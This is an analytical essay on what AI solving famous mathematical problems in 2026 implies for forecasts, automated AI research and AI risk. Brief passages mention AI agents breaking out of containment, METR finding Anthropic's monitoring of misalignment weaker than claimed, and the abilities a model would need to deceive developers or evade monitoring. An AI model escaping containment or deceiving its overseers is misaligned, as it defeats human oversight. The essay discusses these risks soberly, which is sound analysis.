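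Nobody has the answer, so it can't leak into the training data, but an explanation for choosing the problem can. The training data of any model trained since that conversation may include the claim that people will be impressed by an AI that tells a story about why it chose quantum gravity. It may also include thousands of physicists' accounts of why the problem attracts them. A fluent explanation would therefore be poor evidence that the stated reasons led to the choice.

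Announcing the test also defeats part of its purpose. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch believes human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations, and that one can't test for general intelligence the way one tests software. Once Altman has named quantum gravity as the test, an AI that works on it may only be doing what people want. One could instead give a system a large computing budget and no assignment, record what it decides to work on, and judge later whether the choice was a good one. This would be closer to what Deutsch has in mind, and the record would be better evidence than the system's own account.

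Judging the physics would be harder still. No affordable experiment would distinguish between the main theories, so specialists would have to decide. They soon found serious gaps in Chandrasekaran's proposal, but they could argue for years about a version without gaps. OpenAI, whose head suggested the test, would also have an interest in the verdict on any theory its own model produced.

A forecasting question about quantum gravity would need a narrower criterion. This could be a specific calculation that any successful theory must reproduce, or acceptance of a theory by most of a fixed panel of physicists by a certain date. The panel version is easy to resolve, but it is mainly a forecast of what physicists will accept.

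### When a threshold becomes a target

Publishing a threshold gives companies a reason to aim at it, and success may then be weaker evidence about AI in general. Economists call this Goodhart's law. For example, IBM built Deep Blue to reach the oldest AI milestone, winning at chess, and it could do little else. Hassabis's remark early in 2025 suggests that companies were already aiming at the Millennium problems before 2026.

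The objection is weaker for open problems than for exams. A company can raise an exam score by training a model on similar questions, and the model may learn little that is useful elsewhere. But it can't get a correct proof of an open conjecture unless a person or a machine finds one. The company can still spend far more on the listed problems than on others.

A lottery would make this strategy less rewarding. The organizers could publish a pool of 500 problems and choose the 100 that count only after the deadline, using the winning numbers of a named public draw. A company that spent all its money on ten famous problems in the pool and solved every one would score only about 2 out of 100. A system that could solve 30 percent of the pool would score about 30. The judges would also have fewer disputes to settle, since they could ignore solutions to problems that weren't chosen.

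A limit on spending would help too, but outsiders can't easily check what a company spent on its own computers. It is more practical to test models that the public can buy at a published price.

If the companies with the best models try hard to settle P versus NP and fail, we also learn more about what AI can do than if nobody had tried. This is another reason to require records of failed attempts.

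### What is still worth forecasting?

Now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, proving one more famous conjecture would change few people's view of what it can do in mathematics. P versus NP is a partial exception, because forecasters seem to disagree strongly about it.

Questions about price and reliability may be more useful. For example, will a public model solve at least 20 of the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* by the end of 2027, at no more than $300 each? The best result in 2026 was two conjectures. Resolving this question would take almost no human judgment, because the list and budget are fixed and Lean checks the proofs. Its main weakness is that people will publish solutions before the deadline. The organizers would have to exclude any conjecture whose solution appeared before a model's training cutoff, and block the models' web access.

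In physics, it has become difficult to write harder tests with known answers. When Kagan-Kans asked Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists behind TheoPhysEval, whether there would be a second version, he said no, because contributors had already submitted the hardest problems they could. One can keep asking AI about open research, Raju added, "But that's not an evaluation." He is right that an exam needs an answer key, but a forecast can do without one if people agree beforehand on what would settle it.

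An AI could, for instance, register predictions about experiments that nobody has done. Specialists would estimate how likely each prediction was, and two independent laboratories would then run the experiment. A good question would be whether, by the end of 2029, the laboratories will have confirmed at least three effects that the specialists had given less than a 10 percent chance. The low estimates would show in advance that such results would be surprising. The number of predictions would need a limit, because if an AI made 100 predictions that each had a 5 percent chance, about five would come true by luck.

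Choosing good problems is the hardest ability to put into a question. One could test part of what Barkeshli and colleagues ask for by running a system for a month with no assigned problem and having it pick its ten best results. Mathematicians would then compare these with ten results from recent papers by people, without knowing which were which. Forecasters would predict the share of comparisons that the AI wins. The judges would rely on taste and might recognize a machine's style, but they would judge the choice of problem as well as the proof.

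## What does passing the milestone say about an AI's other abilities?

If an AI solved 20 of 100 listed problems, forecasters would mostly want to know what else it could do. Above all, they would want to know whether it could automate AI research, because a company whose models did its researchers' work might improve those models much faster. Simon and Newell expected the methods that prove theorems to be useful to executives too. Chess showed how such an expectation can fail, since programs that mastered the game could do little else, but general-purpose language models solved most of the problems that AI solved in 2026.

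### Why success should carry over

Companies train these models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills that reinforcement learning teaches. The method isn't specific to theorems, because it needs only a supply of tasks and a way to score the answers. Programming and much of AI research have both. Programs can be run against tests, and a new training method can be judged by whether it lowers a model's error on unseen data. This is the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's view that the methods should work on anything with a definite test.

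There is some evidence that AI's mathematical ability improves together with its other abilities. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI progress since 2023 and found that three had sped up, including an index of mathematical benchmarks and the length of the software tasks that models can complete. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. If one change in training improved both mathematics and programming, progress in one is evidence of progress in the other. GPT-6 Astra's nearly perfect score on research calculations in physics also suggests that abilities in different fields improve together.

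### Why it might not

A system that is often wrong can succeed more easily in mathematics than in most fields, because bad proofs are easy to reject and thousands of attempts can run at once. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 97 percent of the time. Without any checking, it completes the whole task only about 22 percent of the time. In a formal proof, the checker catches the wrong steps and the model tries them again, so its mistakes only add to the cost of running it. By contrast, a researcher who misreads an experiment gets no error message and may build months of work on the mistake.

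AI research falls between mathematics and biology in how easily ideas can be tested. A small experiment may take an hour, but the final test of a new training method is a full-scale run. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a page of comments on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI could pose 4,000 mathematical problems and publish the 9 percent that worked, but no company can afford 4,000 of its largest training runs.

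Another reason for caution is that the same question can test different abilities in a person and in a machine. Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician, made this point in an interview with Epoch AI while it was still preparing its list of open problems. A person who needs an intermediate result has to realize that it might exist and then prove it or look for it, while a model that has memorized the literature may recall it. Litt thought a person who scored as well as the models on the original FrontierMath benchmark would probably be a very successful researcher, which the models at that time were not.

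Epoch AI's interviewer had figures from FrontierMath, whose problem writers had rated each problem for the background knowledge, laborious execution and creativity it required. Models did worse on problems that needed more background or execution, but their scores did not correlate with the creativity ratings. People usually infer general ability from a hard exam because the skills involved correlate in humans. These results suggest that those skills don't correlate in the same way in models.

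### What has happened to Litt's examples

Litt also found the models uneven within mathematics. He thought they were better than he was at proving inequalities, where writing code helps, but "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory. This description was fair but went out of date within a year. The unit distance counterexample used deep algebraic number theory, and two celebrated results of the autumn, the zero-free strip and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, concerned the zeta function. A model's current weaknesses are therefore a poor guide to where it will be weak next year.

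His forecasts were also wrong. He expected people and machines together to solve at most one Millennium problem in the next ten years, and AI working autonomously to solve none. He gave about a 15 percent chance that anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis in that time. Two of the problems were solved within a year, though it is still debatable whether AI worked autonomously. He was close about the form of the Riemann proof. He said it should resemble Weil's proof of the simpler version for curves, and Alpöge and Claude started from Stepanov's proof of that version.

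The most informative failed expectation was about which abilities would come first. Litt said that the main obstacle to automating mathematical research, as in other fields, was that models could not do tasks that take a person months. Once they could do software projects of that length, he would not be surprised to see high-quality mathematics as well. But the mathematics came first. By November 2026 AI had solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations, while OpenAI's agents, by its own measurements, still failed at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Solving major problems evidently did not require reliable work on long projects, so it is weaker evidence of such work than Litt's view implied.

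Litt had bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, at odds of three to one, that by early 2030 no AI would regularly and autonomously produce papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* at a cost of about $100,000 each. The October release makes that look like a bad bet, but Litt had already come to think it was a "very poor proxy" for whether AI surpassed people at mathematical research in general. He said that some mathematicians publish in the *Annals* far more often than he does, yet in some areas he can still prove theorems that they can't. If success in one part of mathematics doesn't guarantee success in another, it is even weaker evidence of ability in AI research.

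### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the best direct test of whether models can do AI research. It measures one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The model under test describes an experiment to a second AI, the same one for everyone, which writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The eight tasks include choosing training data and defending a model against hostile prompts. Each attempt gets at most 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

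The main measure is how much computing time a model saves. If the expert needs 20 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 10, the model has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, with 2.3, although the uncertainty is large (1.15 to 4.37) because results differ greatly between tasks. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. Among the leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

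This is good evidence that ability carried over. The acceleration began just before language models started to solve notable open problems, as one would expect if the same improvements caused both. The timing alone wouldn't establish a shared cause, but the same companies' general-purpose models did both kinds of work.

Other results in the study limit the conclusion. The models' final scores, regardless of how quickly they reached them, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Many combined published methods and a few changed one, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so this shows that one can do very well on these tasks without inventing anything, not that people are more inventive. Solving the Riemann hypothesis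 did require invention.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how much the models depend on a clear score by hiding the scoring method in four tasks. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the 0.54 is a lower bound because the experts could see their scores. Still, the drop is in the direction the sceptical argument predicts, and real research seldom has a clear score.

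Models were also worse than the experts at recognizing when a result was due to chance. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Mathematicians working in Lean don't need this skill, because a valid proof passes every time it is checked. TasteVal also gives every participant the problem, so, like the lists of open problems, it doesn't test the ability to choose what to work on.

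### Evidence from inside the companies

If AI could already do most AI research, the companies that build it should be improving their models faster. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that many people at the company felt AI agents were meaningfully speeding up research. It added that overall progress would probably not keep pace with growth in code and experiments.

The company also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

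The subtitle of OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), refers to AI agents' uneven success across research tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Success rates thus differed about threefold within AI research, even though much of this work is programming and much of it has definite tests.

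Models look more capable on benchmarks than in this internal work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the length of the tasks that models can complete four times out of five. Estimates derived from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Benchmark tasks, like stated conjectures, come with instructions and a scoring method, which much of a researcher's ordinary work lacks. If even programming tests overstate what models can do at work by this much, a mathematical result is an uncertain basis for predicting how well they will do there.

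### Better at predicting text

Another way to check whether the improvement is general is to look at pretraining, which all of a model's abilities depend on. OpenAI published how well 13 of its models, beginning with GPT-3.5, predicted the company's own code before any reinforcement learning. The measure is log-perplexity, or loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next.

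Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the company used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct text rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and by about 17 percent a year after it.

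This suggests that the year's mathematical results came from models that were improving broadly and had not merely practised theorems. However, nobody knows a rule for predicting abilities from loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while reinforcement learning made models far more capable. He also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This makes it hard for anyone, including Yudkowsky, to predict a model's next ability from its last one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the company tested on a small amount of text.

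Two broader indices of ability did not show the same bend. METR's researchers suggested in a December 5 note that models differ in how well they use additional output, so a model may predict text better without gaining as much from thinking for longer. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR offers this only as a hypothesis. The bend may also be a one-time event. The commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once and had spare computing power to use. If gw is right, the models did improve broadly, but there is no reason to expect them to keep improving at that pace.

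### How far should a forecast move?

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that AI will automate AI research by a certain date, then learns that an AI has solved a famous problem. How much the forecaster should revise this estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the solution if AI research will be automated by that date, divided by its probability if it won't be.

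1. Turn the probability into odds by dividing the chance that it happens by the chance that it doesn't: 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43.
2. Multiply by the likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 3, the odds become 1.29.
3. Turn the odds back into a probability: 1.29 / (1 + 1.29) = 0.56, or 56 percent.

With a ratio of 1.2, the same steps give 34 percent. It may be easier to see why by imagining 1,000 possible futures.

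| | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Futures in which AI research is automated by the date | 300 | 300 |
| Those in which AI has first solved the problem | 180 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Futures in which it is not | 700 | 700 |
| Those in which AI has solved the problem anyway | 140 (20%) | 350 (50%) |
| Updated probability | 180 / 320 = 56% | 180 / 530 = 34% |

The two columns differ only in how often AI would solve the problem anyway. A ratio of 3 would be reasonable if a general-purpose model solved a problem chosen in advance, on an ordinary budget and without human ideas, and if models had a record of improving at mathematics and research together. A ratio of 1.2 is more suitable if the system had help or was designed for the task, or if success in mathematics had often come without success elsewhere.

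A solved problem is much weaker evidence of a model's other abilities if the company picks which result to announce after seeing them all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model close to automating research would solve 1 percent of famous problems and a weaker model 0.1 percent. If each tries one problem chosen beforehand, the stronger model is ten times as likely to succeed. If each tries 4,000 and the company announces the best result, the stronger model is almost certain to have solved at least one, but the weaker model also has a 98 percent chance. The ratio between their chances falls from 10 to about 1.02, so the announcement provides almost no evidence of which model produced it. The number of successes would still distinguish them, since the stronger model would solve about 40 problems and the weaker one about four.

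Enormous spending has a similar effect, because it lets a weaker system succeed. The cost of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a reason to use a likelihood ratio close to 1.2 for that result alone. The October release deserves a higher ratio, because it covered hundreds of problems, most of them solved cheaply from a single prompt. A ratio of 2 seems defensible, and would raise a probability of 30 percent to 46 percent.

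It would be a mistake to multiply by a new ratio for every theorem, because the results may not be independent. Three independent results at a ratio of 3 each would raise the forecast from 30 to 92 percent, but one new model can produce all three. Mathematical results also add less evidence about an AI's other abilities once those abilities have been tested directly. Similarly, a pupil's physics marks help predict their ability in chemistry, but they add little for a teacher who has already seen the chemistry marks. Anyone who has revised a forecast because of TasteVal and the companies' own figures should revise it only slightly more if an AI solves the Riemann hypothesis.

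### The forecasts of November 10

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has published the most detailed forecasts of automated AI research. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) moved those forecasts sharply earlier. The forecasters all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

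Lifland and colleagues' most important evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues therefore calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In their most aggressive earlier forecast, they had put the chance of this happening by then at less than 4 percent. They then used several methods to estimate when the AI researcher would arrive.

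| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to software research from each gain on a general index of ability | July or December 2027 |
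| Apply the group's full model, keeping only the cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Several of these five confirmations rely on the same company's recent figures, so they are not independent. The central one also has another possible explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have received the same benefit later. AI agents in 2024 were too weak to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so agents may not be needed to explain Anthropic's. If that is right, the 1.7 is too high and most of the dates in the table are too early.

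None of the five methods uses a mathematical result, although OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes proof and its October release by then. AI Futures Project's previous updates had concentrated on programming. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers as evidence in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They preferred the speed-up measure and extrapolated the amount by which it exceeds 1, so one doubling takes a programmer from 1.5 times the normal speed to 2 times.

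Lifland and colleagues say that many factors influenced their November forecasts, and the mathematics may have been among them. But to produce a date, they used measurements of AI research, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ten days later changed none of those measurements.

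## What does it say about the danger from advanced AI?

If AI takes over AI research as soon as Lifland and colleagues expect, developers may end up with systems they cannot control. Some of the people who fear this had long thought that once a machine could solve a famous open problem, dangerous machines would soon follow. AI has now solved several such problems, but people still disagree about whether the danger is close.

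### From fire alarms to canaries

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses an experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to fear of looking foolish in front of others. In a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, he points out that smoke seeping under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but everyone who hears an alarm knows that the others have heard it too, so they can leave without embarrassment.

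Yudkowsky argued that no event would serve as an alarm for AGI by making it respectable to worry. In an extract in the *October 2017 Newsletter* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, he wrote that people who would not act without such an alarm would, at best, "not act until it's too late to help much".

The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes an alarm from a warning shot. A warning shot is a small case of the danger itself, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. An alarm works only if people agree beforehand on what it means. The explainer suggests that an AI winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad could be an alarm. But people had never agreed that a medal would mean AGI was near, and the medals of July 2025 caused no general alarm.

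In the November 2026 post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky treats the Riemann hypothesis as closer to an agreed signal. His argument has five steps.

1. For three decades, people named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.
2. An AI has now helped to prove it, years before forecasters expected.
3. Earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but people had picked this one in advance.
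4. The methods should work on anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI.
5. A threat to human survival could therefore follow soon, at a time nobody can predict.

Yudkowsky compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent enriched, so the company's uranium is not immediately deadly, but the same process may bring it to weapons grade. The comparison fits in one respect, because most of the work of reaching weapons grade is done by the time uranium reaches 15 percent. But physicists can calculate how much work remains, and nobody can calculate how much more it would take to get from an AI that proves a theorem to one that improves itself. The fourth step needs separate evidence, and direct tests of AI research only partly support it.

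### Had people named it in advance?

The first step is a claim about history, so readers can check it against earlier texts. Yudkowsky calls the Riemann hypothesis "the singular math result" that people had named as the canary. Kai Williams used the same image in a headline question that month. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) gives a good example from 2024, when Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who later ran the checks on the proof, said that an AI able to prove the hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet". He added that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems.

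Other texts fit less well. The Swedish mathematician Häggström had meant to cite a 2019 blog post by Scott Alexander about the early language model GPT-2, but when he looked it up, he found that Alexander's example was P versus NP. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni wrote about early warning signs for AI, which he called canaries, in 2020, but his examples included self-driving cars and AI doctors. The sceptics Aaronson remembers from about 2006 spoke of the Millennium problems in general.

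In an older story, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, suggested that a machine told to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. The danger in his story comes from how the machine pursues the goal, and a proof does not serve as a milestone.

The Riemann hypothesis had a special place in mathematicians' minds. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* reports that at a Harvard workshop in October 2024, a group of participants agreed that it didn't matter whether a person or a computer solved their favourite problem. When the magazine's writer asked whether that included the Riemann hypothesis, the mood seemed to cool slightly. This suggests that they were attached to the problem rather than afraid of the computer.

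These texts support a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. People had named solving famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, as a sign of powerful AI, but nobody seems to have counted which problem came up most often. A count would have to rely on dated texts, because people easily remember predictions of whatever has just happened, as Häggström nearly did. The argument does not depend on the stronger claim, because AI also solved Navier–Stokes, another problem on the Clay list.

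### Should the sceptics keep their word?

Aaronson's argument is about consistency and doesn't depend on which problem people named. He asks people to imagine sending the news of late summer 2026 back twenty years, and to consider whether their earlier selves would have called it the start of a singularity, a runaway advance in AI that transforms society. He says his would have, and he allows "no backsies". He calls believing in powerful AI after it has solved Navier–Stokes "the epistemic bare minimum" and compares it to accepting Jesus after the Second Coming.

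This is a good argument against people who said what would change their minds and then quietly changed the test. It is weaker as evidence of danger, because the sceptics of 2006 had no special knowledge of what solving a Millennium problem would show about an AI. Many of them probably assumed that only a machine with general intelligence could solve one. If they now think that a less general machine has done so, they can reasonably conclude that their test was bad, as others concluded about chess. But they should explain what was wrong with the old test and name a new one before AI passes it.

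The old sceptics had also named a second sign, AI agents breaking out of containment, and Aaronson counts that one as fulfilled too. An escape is harder to dismiss than a solved problem because it is an example of the behaviour that people fear, rather than only a sign of ability.

### Ability is not intent

A proof shows what an AI can do when asked, but not what it would try to do unasked. This is a sound reply to the warning-sign argument, but it only limits how much the proof should change an estimate of danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires an AI able to cause one (a 30 percent chance), an AI or a user that tries to (20 percent if the first condition holds), and safeguards that fail (50 percent if the first two hold). The risk is then 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50, or 3 percent. If the year's mathematical results are twice as likely when the first condition holds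 as when it does not, the 30 percent rises to about 46 percent. The total risk then rises by about half, to 4.6 percent, even though the proof doesn't change the other two figures.

How reassuring the reply is depends on how much people know about the models' aims and the safeguards. In October 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. But METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

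If the risk from advanced AI is low because models cannot yet do enough harm, any sign of greater ability, including progress in mathematics, weakens the case for reassurance. If the risk were low because the models reliably had good aims, a new theorem would hardly change it. METR made its assessment in July, before AI had solved any Millennium problem. However, proving a theorem demonstrates few of the abilities that matter most here, which are those a model would need to deceive its developers or evade their monitoring for a long time.

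Another reply is that proving a theorem gives an AI no access to the world. A Lean proof can't move money or make a virus, so this reply would hold for an AI that could produce only proofs. But most of the systems that solved problems in 2026 were general-purpose models, and companies connect such models to the web, software and sometimes laboratories. A model's access to the world depends on those connections, whether or not it has proved anything.

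### Was the problem just easier than expected?

Two days after the Riemann announcement, Häggström wrote that the proof frightened him. He thinks mathematical ability has much in common with skill at AI research, and that within months the best models may be good enough at AI research to start improving themselves. He also considers the most obvious objection, that AI may have solved the problem sooner than people expected because the problem was easier than they expected.

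Nate Soares, MIRI's president, accepts that point but replies that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, finding radically more efficient AI algorithms may be "easier than expected" too. Häggström reports that about a month before the proof, Terence Tao had suggested 2050 as the date for a solution. If one of the best mathematicians alive could be wrong by 24 years in his own subject, nobody should be very confident about how long it will take to automate AI research.

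Soares's reply is a good reason for wider uncertainty, but it does not show which other estimates are too long. A better way to train models might be as easy to find as the chain of theta lifts, or finding it might take a series of large experiments that nobody can speed up. One surprise is not enough to tell which. For the same reason, any single solved problem is a poor measure of danger, and a forecaster would learn more by testing directly for the abilities that could cause harm.

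### When the mathematics itself is dangerous

A mathematical discovery in cryptography can do harm even if whoever makes it has no laboratory or robots. Encryption protects bank accounts and private messages with problems that are easy to set but hard to solve. A computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. RSA, one of the main encryption systems, relies on this. Someone who found a fast method could read other people's messages.

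The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no such effect. An attacker whose method worked only if the hypothesis was true could have used it before the proof. But AI has also found weaknesses in cryptography itself. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) distinguishes published research on new encryption standards from undisclosed findings about systems already in use.

The published research concerns post-quantum cryptography. A large enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, so NIST, the US standards agency, has been issuing replacements since 2024. Several rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a lattice-based candidate for a future standard. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model did most of the research, while people directed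 it, supplied computing power and checked the work extensively. No software in use had to change. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says the company showed HAWK's designers the attack in June.

On November 30 Anthropic published an attack on the mathematics behind two standards that NIST had adopted. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, describes the attack as theoretical and reports that it weakens the mathematics only slightly. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports that independent cryptographers found it would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are also impractical.

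The undisclosed findings are more serious. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, told operators of its most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery. The NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster move (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

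Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect the post-quantum standards, and NIST (2026) says it remains confident in those.

Neither the companies nor the agencies have named the affected systems, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. Soghoian complains that the silence has caused panic and may lead to a hasty and expensive upgrade. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to take the findings seriously, since they had not expected to finish upgrading their systems for several years but now aim to do so in the first half of 2027. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. Speed matters because an upgrade cannot protect messages copied before it.

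### Can a discovery trigger safety measures?

In response to the cryptographic findings, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The agency is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, let it see significant findings first, and limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses. The report relies on two anonymous sources, and Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

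Sam Altman said the government was right to take these decisions, given its strong interest in encryption. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of the anonymous sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, the pause can delay the spread of an attack by a few months at most. The delay helps if people use it to replace the weak systems, but researchers who can't study the weaknesses may be slower to find the next one.

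This response followed a finding that threatened specific systems. An AI's proof of a famous theorem would give officials much less to act on. The major AI companies, however, have written capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they plan to strengthen their safeguards.

| Framework | Main areas covered | Threshold closest to scientific discovery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Fully automated AI research, or helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological or chemical threat |
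| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026 version) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research | Automating or greatly accelerating the work of large, top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | Weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI |

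None of these versions has a threshold for solving an open problem or for scientific discovery in general. Anthropic's comes closest because it covers replacing whole research teams, but that is different from proving one theorem, even the Riemann hypothesis. The omission is sensible because most discoveries are harmless, and companies should base their strictest rules on abilities that could directly cause harm.

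A solved problem alone is too weak a reason to stop all training, but it could prompt more safety testing. A company could keep a fixed list of hard problems. Whenever an internal model solved one, the company would repeat its tests for dangerous abilities and inform outside evaluators before giving more staff access to the model. This would cost little if there turned out to be no danger, while stopping all training would cost far more. If the tests cost $1 million and could prevent a loss of $1 billion, they would be worth running whenever the chance of preventing it was above one in a thousand.

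The rule would have to apply inside the company, because the public finds out late. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased model, and OpenAI got its October results with another unreleased model. Anthropic paused its cryptographic research in October, but the public heard of the undisclosed weaknesses only in December. The companies won't give the exact dates of discovery. Anyone who waits for an announcement may be responding to what a model could do months earlier.

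An internal trigger also requires outsiders who can check that the company acts on it. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
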